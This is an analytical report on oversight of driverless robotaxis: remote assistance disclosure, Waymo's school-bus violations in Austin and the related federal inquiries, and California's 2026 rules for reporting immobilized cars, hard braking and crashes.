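Markey asked how often the cars requested help, and in what proportion of sessions a person's input changed the car's plan. None of the seven companies gave a rate. Waymo defended withholding the figures most fully. It wrote that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well the ADS performs, because the car often sends a request as a precaution and usually resolves the matter itself. It added that requests per mile have fallen materially over time, and that exact figures would help competitors judge its progress. May Mobility argued that companies define these measures differently, so comparisons could mislead.

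California's disengagement reports are a good reason to take that last argument seriously. Ranking companies by remote assistance requests per mile would invite the same distortions, and it would also count a question about traffic cones the same as a check for litter on the back seat.

Motional told Markey that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% now. It attributes the change to its cars getting better at changing lanes and going around things. Without the total number of requests, these percentages don't show whether the cars need help less often overall. Suppose the cars made 100 requests over some distance in 2022, 90 of them about such obstacles. The drop to 6% could mean that the total over the same distance has fallen to about 11, with ten requests still about other things. It could also mean that the total is still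 100, with requests about obstacles down to six and all others up from ten to 94.

Waymo's objection to raw totals applies to only half of Markey's question, however. The proportion of sessions that changed the car's plan would separate precautionary requests from more important ones, and it would support Waymo's case if most requests make no difference. Waymo's concern about competitors is a better reason to withhold a breakdown by city and hour than to withhold one national rate, and a company could still give the data to a regulator in confidence.

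Markey's main argument is that companies cannot claim full autonomy while hiding how much human help their cars use. In Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that companies keep the numbers quiet because publishing them would reveal how far away truly autonomous vehicles are. She may be right, but how often cars request help would not show this on its own, because it depends on both the software's limits and how cautiously engineers have set the threshold for requesting it. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends Waymo, objects to treating the matter as a revelation because Waymo described its system publicly in 2024, although that description did not include the numbers Markey wants.

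The case for disclosure is stronger when the cars and the staff are treated as one system. Koopman's criticism of Cruise is consistent with this view, since he argued that its car should have needed a remote assistant's approval before moving again. The safety of the service depends partly on any assistant who can prevent or cause a harmful movement. Waymo compiled its crash record with a particular number of workers, level of training and rate of requests. If it had ten times as many cars and the same number of workers, that record would be good evidence of the larger service's safety only if requests per car had fallen far enough. A regulator needs the request rate to check that, even if passengers have little use for it.

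Companies would have to report more than a single total of remote assistance requests. They would need to report requests per million miles for each software release, the share of requests that an assistant answered before the car resolved them, the share of answers that changed the car's plan, and the errors that reviewers found. Companies could still define these measures differently, but it would be harder for a company to make its results look better just by setting its cars to request help less often.

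### Laws on remote staff

Markey (2026) asked NHTSA on March 31 to investigate the companies' remote operations. His letter is more moderate than his office's report. He accepts that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important form of redundancy, but argues that they can introduce new risks without proper oversight.

On the same day, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for assistants' location and qualifications, for delay, and for reporting. He does not appear to have introduced it by early October. His separate AV Safety Data Act of January 29 would make NHTSA require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). That bill would supply the mileage missing from federal crash data, but its announced requirements do not include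 how often vehicles receive remote assistance.

California has gone further with Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. Most of it takes effect on July 1, 2028. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in California. The digest of the law on CalMatters also applies this rule to remote drivers. The rule therefore seems not to cover Waymo's staff in the Philippines, as long as they only give advice and do not drive the cars remotely.

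The most disputed proposal was a staffing ratio in an earlier version of the bill, which required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three vehicles. If the ratio applied to all 3,000 of Waymo's cars, the company would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the ratio treated two very different jobs as one and ignored how many requests cars made per hour, trip or mile. The objection is sound, but companies keep their request rates secret, so legislators could hardly have based a ratio on them. Holland & Knight's account of the signed law mentions no ratio, but the summary in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) still listed one on October 2, possibly from the earlier version.

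According to Holland & Knight, the law instead requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous assistance or remote driving sessions. This covers peaks in demand, which an average number of workers per car doesn't show, but the capacity is of little use if no workers are free to respond. Companies will also have to give the California DMV quarterly records on crashes, immobilizations and the response times of technicians sent to stranded cars, and the department will publish summaries for each company. Holland & Knight's list of these records does not include the number of help requests from cars.

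## The school-bus violations of 2025 and 2026

Records of remote assistance became evidence in a federal investigation of Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Between August 2025 and mid-January 2026, cameras on the city's buses recorded about 24 violations by Waymo cars. Waymo traced some of them to a software fault, updated its cars and filed a recall, but the violations continued.

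The case tests whether the ADS recognises a stopped school bus and stops for it, whether the update fixed the fault, and whether the ADS rejects unsafe advice.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Date of the software release that contains the fault |
| Mid-September | The release reaches the fleet broadly |
| September 22 | First event that Waymo later links to the fault; a Waymo car also drives around a bus in Atlanta |
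| October 17 | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| November 20 | The Austin school district has counted 19 violations |
| December 1 | First reported violation after the end of the update |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| December 19 | The Austin count reaches at least 22 |
| January 12, 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer |
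| March 25 | Another violation in Austin draws federal investigators |
| November 6 | NHTSA opens a second inquiry, into the repair |

### Evidence from the buses

NHTSA learned of the problem from a news report. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), the document that opened the agency's inquiry, describes a driverless car in Atlanta that approached a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. The document lists one incident and no crashes, but NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

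These violations would not have appeared in SGO crash reports, because none involved a crash. In January 2026, however, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Collisions with pedestrians are reportable, and NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the car had driven cautiously enough near the school.

In Austin, most of the public evidence came from the school district. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses have cameras. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that footage of a suspected violation goes automatically to a contractor, BusPatrol. The vehicle's registered owner, which for a robotaxi is Waymo, then receives a citation by mail.

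These cameras have two advantages over a company's own records. Waymo doesn't decide which events they capture, and they record human drivers in the same way. The district had a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all vehicles, so Waymo's share was well under 1%. That share can't be used to compare Waymo with human drivers, because it depends mostly on how many Waymo cars there are in Austin.

The camera videos of cars passing buses also don't show which software release a car was running or why it moved. The district's counts leave out the times when a Waymo car waited correctly. Places without such cameras may have no record at all. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations by Waymo cars, which is weak evidence that none occurred unless somebody was systematically looking for them.

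### The fault that Waymo found

Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company's software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on to clear the road.

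The features for priority vehicles existed before the fault but caused this behaviour only once the predictions changed, so testing either part alone might have missed the problem. This shows why miles driven on an earlier release are uncertain evidence about the next one.

Waymo's own monitoring worked to some extent. It found the event of September 22, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued past the extended stop arm. Nobody issued a citation for it, so a count of citations would have missed it. In October, Waymo's engineers identified the fault while analysing an increase in such events. On October 30, a company committee decided to install a correction outside the normal release schedule.

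The fault does not seem to explain every violation the cameras recorded. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from September 25 to November 14. Austin alone had 19 violations by November 14, so at least seven were not among the 12. The district's violations also go back to the first week of classes in August, before the release was in broad use. A district official told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. The first behavior fits the fault well, but the second fits less well because the fault affected cars that were already stopped or stopping.

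Even before the update, there was therefore strong evidence that the software did not reliably obey stopped school buses. The nineteen videos prove that it sometimes failed, but they do not show whether it failed at one bus in 50 or one in 50,000.

### Did the update work?

On November 20, Austin ISD's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They wrote that five of the 19 violations had occurred after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

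Those five violations are weaker evidence against the update than the letter suggests. Waymo did not finish installing the update until November 17, and Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the 19 videos to no later than November 14, so each of the five cars could have been running the old release. The videos do support the district's complaint that Waymo's assurance was premature.

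NHTSA took up the matter four days later. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of the agency's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at those hours, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo said the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

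The December 1 violation is harder to dismiss because every affected car had the update by then. District police told Fox Business that the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo car passed (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*). The local station KXAN later counted at least 22 violations up to December 19, with children visible in seven of the videos, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. The total was 24 by mid-January.

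These later violations show that the cars still did not reliably obey the law around stopped school buses. The original fault may have survived, or the update may have removed it and left other causes in place. Other causes would also explain the violations that Waymo had never linked to the fault. Telling which explanation is right requires the cars' logs, particularly any record of whether the ADS had again calculated that it was blocking a priority vehicle.

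Waymo told The Independent that its performance had materially improved since the update. The district's counts weakly support this. The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to mid-November, then five in roughly six school weeks up to mid-January. At the old rate, six weeks would have produced about nine on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of five or fewer. Waymo's national mileage roughly doubled between October and February. If its Austin fleet grew too, violations per mile fell by more than the weekly count, which makes Waymo's case somewhat stronger.

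Waymo and the district also worked together to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, using seven buses and two Waymo cars. This was a sensible way to look for remaining causes, but the district recorded more violations afterwards.

### The question on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate companies, opened its own investigation (HWY26FH007) in January 2026. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12.

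A school bus heading west had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The undivided street has two through lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 35 mph. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction in the left through lane was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed in the eastbound lane to its right.

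A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car then set off and passed the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, five of them driven by humans, and there were no crashes.

The record of the assistance session suggests that this incident had a different cause from the fault in the recall. The ADS had stopped correctly and had enough evidence of a school bus to send a query about the bus's signals, and it moved after a person gave the wrong answer. On the bus's cameras, this would look very much like the original fault, because the car stopped for a school bus and then drove on too early. The incident is therefore poor evidence that the November update failed to correct that fault, but strong evidence that correcting it was not enough to make the service obey the law.

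This incident is also the clearest public counterexample to the claim that the ADS rejects unsafe advice. Waymo, like the six other companies that replied to Senator Markey, gave that assurance after the incident. The ADS may still reliably reject advice that would make it hit a person or an object, and Waymo stresses in its recall report that the sensors for avoiding collisions kept working while its cars passed buses. But the stop rule exists to protect a child who may run out from where no sensor can detect her, so a check that looks only for people already in the way cannot replace it.

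One incident is not enough to estimate how often assistants answer wrongly or how often the ADS accepts the error. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have missed the lights, seen poor images, or misunderstood "active signals", and the session video could help determine which. The wrong answer came from one of Waymo's American centres, which matters for the dispute over foreign staff. It shows that an American workplace doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but not that staff in the Philippines do better.

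The NTSB also mentions a violation on January 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route. The Austin radio station Talk1370 reports in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* that the agency was also looking into the March 25 violation.

### The records NHTSA demanded

NHTSA had asked for much of the missing evidence in December. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and to give, for each incident, the software version and the time the car requested help. The agency also asked for all video of the assistants' involvement.

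For incidents that were not reportable as crashes, NHTSA asked for video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it. The agency also asked to see, alongside the video, the ADS's planned paths and its predictions of what other road users would do. An investigator could use these to see whether the ADS moved because it had classified itself as blocking the bus, because an assistant had advised it to move, or because it had not recognised the stop signals.

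NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Investigators need this figure to calculate a failure rate, and the district's cameras cannot provide it. In its recall report, Waymo says its safety board considered how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, but it gives no figures for human drivers or its own cars.

### No collisions, and better than people?

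Waymo's main defence is its crash record. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said in January that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

None of the 24 illegal passes led to a collision, which is reassuring about the children involved but is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the same 95% standard as for a fleet without deaths, the chance of a collision per pass could still be as high as about 12%. No one thinks the risk is that high, but 24 passes are too few to show that it is low. A collision also requires a child to step out at the wrong moment, so even a driver who ignored every school bus could go a long time without hitting anyone.

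Waymo also told The Independent that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. This corresponds to the 92% reduction in its published research, but so few of the miles in that research were driven near school buses that the cars could do badly around buses without changing the figure much.

The comparison with human drivers may still favour Waymo. Five people drove past the bus on East Oltorf Street, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. The district's police instead compare repeat violations. Fox 7 Austin reports that about 98% of people who receive a citation do not receive another, while Waymo kept receiving them. This is unfair to Waymo in one respect, since a fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does. But the cars share their software, so a correction that works should change the behaviour of all of them at once,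 while a citation to a human driver can teach only that driver.

### The second inquiry

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall remedy was adequate. This replaced its first inquiry, which it closed. The agency will also look for the causes of the incidents that followed the software update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the update.

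The period after the update was much longer than the two months in which the faulty release was in broad use, and Waymo's mileage had grown, so the fact that most incidents came after the update does not mean it made the cars worse. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. The news site Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) found only eight Austin citations listed openly in the agency's document. If NHTSA's total includes all 19 of the district's early violations, it must also include at least 20 later ones, far more than the press has described. Waymo's own logs are the most likely source for the rest.

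Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is compatible with the later incidents, which could have occurred mainly between November 2025 and March. Allowing for the summer holidays, Waymo's claim covers roughly 20 school weeks. Even at a rate of one violation every two weeks, about ten would have been likely, so having none would be strong evidence of improvement in districts with bus cameras. It would not show that the November update was responsible, since Waymo has released other software since then. Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can yet check whether the company's monitoring found incidents that did not lead to citations.

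NHTSA has not concluded that the remedy was inadequate, but if it does, it could seek a new or wider recall. Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, had already judged that the recall did not fully address the problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in early 2027 at the soonest. The NTSB intends to determine the probable cause and recommend ways to prevent similar incidents.

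## Stopped vehicles, hard braking and California's reporting rules of 2026

A driverless car that stops and stays in a traffic lane can hold up a bus, a tram or a fire engine, but its operator does not have to report this under the SGO unless there is a crash. San Francisco's transport and fire officials raised this problem in 2023, when Cruise and Waymo wanted the state's permission to expand their paid driverless services. The officials described cars that had blocked fire engines, entered emergency scenes and delayed public transport. Their evidence came largely from people who happened to be there, so it showed that such stops occurred but not how often.

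On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that require companies to report stuck cars, hard braking and mileage. By then, many cars had stopped at once in San Francisco.

### The power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. Waymo said that some of its cars stood at junctions because they were waiting for remote assistants to confirm what to do at dark lights, and that staff received more requests than they could answer promptly.

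Suppose a fleet of 600 cars shares 30 remote assistants, and each answer takes 15 seconds. The assistants can then give at most 120 answers a minute.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut | Power cut, with half as many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time between one car's questions | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Answers given per minute | 10 | 120 | 96 |
| Time each car stands per question | 15 seconds | 2 minutes | About 15 seconds |
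| Cars standing at any moment | 2 or 3 | 240 | 24 |

In the middle column, the cars would send more requests than the assistants could answer, and the queue would grow until each car spent two minutes stopped for every three it drove. If the cars handled half of the dark traffic lights without requesting help, the assistants could keep up again and the number of stopped cars would fall by 90%. Hiring another 30 assistants would have a similar effect.

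Asking for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for one car at a broken light, but it is a risk when an event affects a whole district, because all the cars follow the same rule and send their requests at once. A company's average number of requests per mile would not reveal this risk.

### Which stops count as immobilizations

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 sets the rules for test fleets, and its *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8 sets those for deployed fleets, which may charge passengers. Both keep the December 2025 draft's definition of vehicle immobilization, which covers a driverless car stuck in a travel lane only if someone has to retrieve or drive it.

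A robotaxi might stop behind a broken-down lorry at 5 p.m. and block the lane for 20 minutes before an assistant proposes a path around the lorry and the ADS drives the car away. As the definition is worded, this is not an immobilization, because nobody retrieved or drove the car, so the company does not have to report it. If another robotaxi blocks traffic for only two minutes before a remote driver steers it to the kerb, that is an immobilization, and the company must report it.

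Under the same reading, any car that stopped at a junction where the traffic lights were out during the December 2025 power cut, then drove on after a remote assistant answered, would not count as immobilized. A similar power cut today could therefore cause hundreds of long stops but very few reported immobilizations.

The reporting form makes the boundary less clear. California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* includes "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways of removing a car from the lane. If an assistant's command was enough to move the car, the stop would not seem to meet the definition. The option may be meant for unusual commands, such as Waymo's tool for moving a stranded car onto the shoulder, or for cars that moved a little and still needed retrieval. A company that reads it more broadly could report the 20-minute stop, while a competitor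 that relies on the definition leaves it out. Their totals would then differ because they interpreted the rules differently, as happened with disengagement counts.

For each immobilization, the company gives the date and time, the vehicle identification number, the coordinates, the speed limit and the number of minutes the car stood before a person drove it. It also lists what it tried before anyone intervened and how the car finally left the lane. Codes mark whether the car:

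- blocked an emergency vehicle, or a police or fire station
- stopped on rail tracks
- interfered with the scene of an active emergency
- was one of several immobilized cars from the same company blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other

These fields provide much of the information San Francisco's officials wanted about fire engines and trams. They provide less about buses because there is no code for a blocked bus. The 50-metre limit would miss cars stuck at neighbouring junctions 100 metres apart, but an analyst could find those cars from the times and the coordinates, which are precise to about 11 metres.

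The number of minutes a car was immobilized is probably the most useful field. A company with 20 immobilizations of 40 minutes each blocks traffic for 800 minutes, while a company with 100 immobilizations of five minutes each blocks it for only 500. The field is harder to fill in for a towed car, because it covers the time until a person drives the car, and no one drives a car that is being towed.

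The form has no field for the cause or the software version. It includes a narrative column, but the instructions call for a description only when none of the four codes applies. If immobilizations doubled in October, a regulator could see the increase but couldn't tell whether a new software release, a storm or a street festival caused it.

### When hard braking is reportable

A braking event is reportable if the posted speed limit is at least 35 mph, the ADS brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, and the car loses at least 3 metres per second (6.7 mph). Five metres per second squared is about half the acceleration of a falling object, and braking that hard can throw a bag off a seat.

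The following examples are invented and all take place on a road with a 35 mph limit.

| Braking | Speed lost | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² for 0.5 seconds | 3.0 m/s (6.7 mph) | Yes, just |
| 8 m/s² for 0.4 seconds | 3.2 m/s (7.2 mph) | No, too short |
| 4.9 m/s² for 3 seconds | 14.7 m/s (33 mph) | No, too gentle |

In the last case the car goes from 33 mph to a standstill without a reportable event. Any threshold produces odd results near the cutoff, and this one is at least based on a physical quantity. A test driver's caution doesn't affect the count, because only braking by the ADS is included. A company could still lower its count by having its cars brake at just under 5 metres per second squared whenever there is room. That might make rides more comfortable and surprise fewer following drivers, but it would also lengthen stopping distances.

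The speed-limit condition excludes more events than the braking threshold does in dense city districts, where many streets have limits of 25 mph. If the taxi in the invented example braked for the pedestrian behind the delivery van on such a street, its company would not have to report the braking, however hard it was. People also step out between parked vehicles most often on these streets.

For each event, the company states what kind of object the ADS perceived, how far away it was and how quickly the car was closing on it. An analyst can use the last two to judge whether the braking was necessary. To avoid an object that keeps a constant speed, a car must brake at a rate of at least

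(closing speed)² / (2 × distance)

If the closing speed is 10 metres per second and the object is 25 metres away, the car needs to brake at 2 metres per second squared. Braking at 6 would be three times as hard as necessary and may endanger the driver behind. If the object is only 8 metres away, the car needs to brake at 6.25. It may have started braking this late because a child ran out or because the ADS was slow to detect her, and the form has no field that separates the two.

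Companies can also enter "no recognized object". Several such entries at the same place would strongly suggest that something there, perhaps a shadow or a reflection, makes the cars brake unnecessarily. Light rear-end collisions caused by such braking often go unreported under the SGO, so the braking reports could partly fill that gap.

But they will do so for only a small share of robotaxi driving. Companies must report braking events every month for their test fleets. They also submit 12 months of events when they first apply for a deployment permit, but after that they have to report a deployed fleet's events only if the California DMV asks. Waymo alone drives more miles in deployment than all companies combined drive in testing, so most of the hard braking by California's robotaxis, including any change after a new software release, will stay in the companies' own logs.

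### Crashes, mileage and deadlines

For crashes in California, companies must send the state the full report they must file with NHTSA, by the same deadlines. The state will presumably receive the narratives that companies ask NHTSA to keep confidential and that federal law bars the agency from sharing. The duty applies to deployed fleets as well as test fleets, so Cruise's reason for filing no narrative report with the department in October 2023 would no longer hold.

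Adopting the federal thresholds also narrows California's crash record. The state used to require a report of any test-car crash that caused damage, but a company can now leave out a bump from behind that causes $800 in damage, as it can in federal reports. If NHTSA abolishes the SGO, companies must keep reporting to California under the June 2025 version. But if NHTSA only revises it, deployed fleets may follow the revised version, so a weaker federal order could also weaken the state's data.

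Companies must also report the miles that each car drove in automated mode, which provides the denominator that the SGO lacks. The mileage and immobilization reports both identify the car, so the department can check whether a few faulty vehicles account for most of the stops. But the mileage reports don't include where the cars drove, so the department can't calculate a rate for each neighbourhood. This limits comparisons between a company that works downtown and one that works in the suburbs.

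| Record | Test fleets | Deployed robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in California | Federal deadlines: five days or monthly | The same |
| Immobilizations | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Only with the first permit application |
| Miles driven by each car | Monthly, separately for each type of testing permit | Quarterly |
| Takeovers after a system failure | Monthly, for cars with a test driver | None, because the duty covers only Level 3 cars |
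| Police notices | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | The same |

When companies report system failures, they can no longer leave out a takeover on the grounds that a simulation predicted nothing bad would have happened without it. Waymo left out some disengagements for this reason.

California generally requires a company with nothing to report to say so, a requirement NHTSA dropped in 2025. This helps outsiders tell a month without immobilizations from a missing report. The test-fleet duties in the table, apart from crash reports and police notices, begin 120 days after the rules take effect. If the rules took effect on adoption, those duties began on August 26, 2026, and the first full quarter for deployed fleets would be July to September. Year-to-year comparisons won't be possible for some time.

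The deployment rules do not require the California DMV to publish the reports, although it published the disengagement reports for years. Senate Bill 1246 will require public summaries, but most of that law does not take effect until July 2028. The Public Utilities Commission, which separately authorises companies to carry passengers, keeps its own reporting requirements for robotaxi services.

### Calls from emergency crews

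Incident reports filed weeks later can't help a firefighter whose engine is blocked by a robotaxi. From July 1, 2026, companies that apply to deploy driverless cars, or to change an existing deployment permit, must certify that emergency officials can reach them on a dedicated telephone line. Staff must answer within 30 seconds and already know the vehicle's situation. An official next to the car must also be able to reach them within 30 seconds through a voice link in the vehicle. These staff must be able to immobilize the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

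A power cut would put the most strain on the telephone line, because dispatchers call most when remote assistants are busiest. None of the regular reports includes how long officials waited for an answer, so if a dispatcher spends half an hour on hold, the department will learn of it from the city.

Officials can also close an area to robotaxis, for as long as they specify, by sending an electronic message called an emergency geofence. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. That deadline covers only the company's instruction, so a car that is already stuck, or waiting in a long queue for a remote assistant, may stay where it is. Geofences are therefore better at keeping more cars away from a fire than at removing a car that is already blocking the street.

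### Police notices

Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes this as enabling police to cite companies for moving violations, but the rules attach no fine to a notice. The notice mainly puts the violation on record with the DMV, which can then demand an explanation or act against the company's permit.

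The officer records the alleged violation, time, place and licence plate, and confirms that the ADS was engaged. In a traffic stop, the officer must leave the notice in the car with its registration papers, and may also give it to a company representative at the scene. The company must forward the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer believes the car's behaviour put people at risk of injury. The rules do not define when the company has received a notice left in an empty car. If the officer did not stop the car, they must send copies to both the company and the department within 72 hours, so the department does not rely on the company to learn of the alleged violation.

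Like footage from the cameras on Austin's school buses, the notices are evidence that a company did not select. They are much less systematic than the cameras, because an officer has to be there, notice the violation and decide to write it up. A rise in notices could mean that the cars are driving worse, that more cars are on the road, or that police have become used to the form. Notices will be more useful for finding a repeated fault, such as several illegal turns at one junction, than for comparing companies.

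### Demands for information and limits on permits

The department can also ask for details that the standard forms leave out. If it receives a credible report of an incident from another agency or the public, it can demand information from the company. It can ask the company to identify every incident of the same type and to supply video and the software version. The department can suspend the company's permit for failing to respond or for giving misleading information.

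The 2026 rules also let the department limit a permit without suspending it. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, shrink the ODD, cut operating hours or require a person in the car. If robotaxis repeatedly blocked a fire station at night, for example, the department could close the surrounding streets to them after dark while the rest of the service continued. A regulator may be more willing to use a limited penalty than to shut down a service that thousands of people use.

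The department normally gives a company with a deployment permit 30 days' notice before restricting its fleet, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can then request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have the restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem. For test fleets, the rules require notice only before a suspension or revocation, and the notice period is 15 days.

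The department may also immediately suspend deployed cars under an open federal recall of their ADS. The text does not define "open", which matters for software because a company can update its cars before it files a recall. Waymo finished its update three weeks before it filed the school-bus recall, so it could have argued that nothing remained to be repaired, even though its cars kept passing buses.

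### What the industry opposed

The department published its first draft in April 2025 and held a public hearing in San Francisco that June. It then revised the text twice, taking further comments each time. Companies won many of the changes they asked for and reacted mildly to the final rules. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026) reports that Waymo was reviewing the rules and appreciated the chance to inform the state's approach.

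The draft would have required applicants for driverless permits to describe fully what caused each braking event and what they had done about it. The California DMV dropped this requirement because someone would have had to review every event by hand. That objection is fair for a large fleet, but as a result the braking reports contain measurements without explanations. The department could have required explanations for a random sample of events, which would have taken much less work.

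Companies also objected to the equipment rules, arguing that only NHTSA can prescribe a vehicle's design, that cars built without a steering wheel could not offer firefighters manual controls, and that published instructions for overriding a car could help people misuse it. The California DMV agreed to apply the override requirements only to cars that have an override system, but it kept the instructions in the plan that companies publish for emergency crews. Crews who meet a car without manual controls will depend more heavily on remote staff answering within 30 seconds.

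The first draft would have required driverless cars to positively identify emergency vehicles from every agency in their area. The final rules require the ADS to detect and respond to active emergency vehicles as traffic law demands. This is probably better, since a car can yield to an ambulance without knowing which agency owns it. The department also dropped its plan to issue individual permits to remote assistants, though remote drivers still need them. It reasoned that assistants do not drive, and that permits would be a burden when staff change often.

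The California DMV made one concession that bears directly on blocked streets. The draft would have required applicants to disclose how many people they had available to retrieve stranded cars, where those people were based and how quickly they could arrive. Companies objected that these details change constantly, and the DMV removed the requirement, noting that it could still ask for the information after a serious event. But constant change is a reason to require regular reports. Senate Bill 1246 will restore part of this information by requiring records of technicians' response times.

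## Common formats and data sharing across companies and countries

Researchers can compare California's counts of hard braking and immobilized cars with another state's or country's only if both places define the events the same way. Pooled records could show whether every company's cars struggle with the same situations, such as fire scenes and dark traffic lights, or whether one company does worse than the rest. Each company chooses most of its own triggers, and each government writes its own reporting rules.

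### Two companies, two triggers

Suppose two companies, North and South, both count near misses. North's software flags an encounter when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. South's flags one when the car brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared.

| Encounter | Shortest time to collision | Braking | North counts it | South counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped van 20 m ahead, closing at 10 m/s | 2.0 s | 5 m/s² | No | Yes |
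| Slower cyclist 4 m ahead, closing at 3 m/s | 1.3 s | 1.5 m/s² | Yes | No |
| Pedestrian 12 m ahead, closing at 10 m/s | 1.2 s | 6 m/s² | Yes | Yes |
| Cyclist overtaken with 30 cm to spare | None, because the paths do not cross | None | No | No |

Each fleet drives 100,000 miles and meets the van 60 times, the slower cyclist 15 times, the pedestrian five times and the overtaken cyclist ten times. North reports 20 near misses and South reports 65, although their cars drove identically. The combined total of 85 is not meaningful because the two companies use different triggers. If both used North's trigger, the total would be 40, and if both used South's, it would be 130.

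Nobody can convert one company's count into the other's afterwards. Even if both had saved the speeds, distances and braking for each flagged encounter, a researcher applying North's rule to South's files would miss the 15 encounters with the slower cyclist, because South never saved them. Companies therefore have to agree on a trigger before they record, or save a much wider set of encounters and filter it later. Both triggers also miss the cyclist whom the car passed too closely.

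### What else has to match

Severity scales also differ. In 2021, UN experts drafting reporting rules had one scale with two grades, "critical" and "non-critical", and the Netherlands offered another with four: critical, hazardous, major and minor. The papers describing these scales are listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. An analyst can merge the four grades into two if the boundaries match, but splitting two grades into four requires going back to the records.

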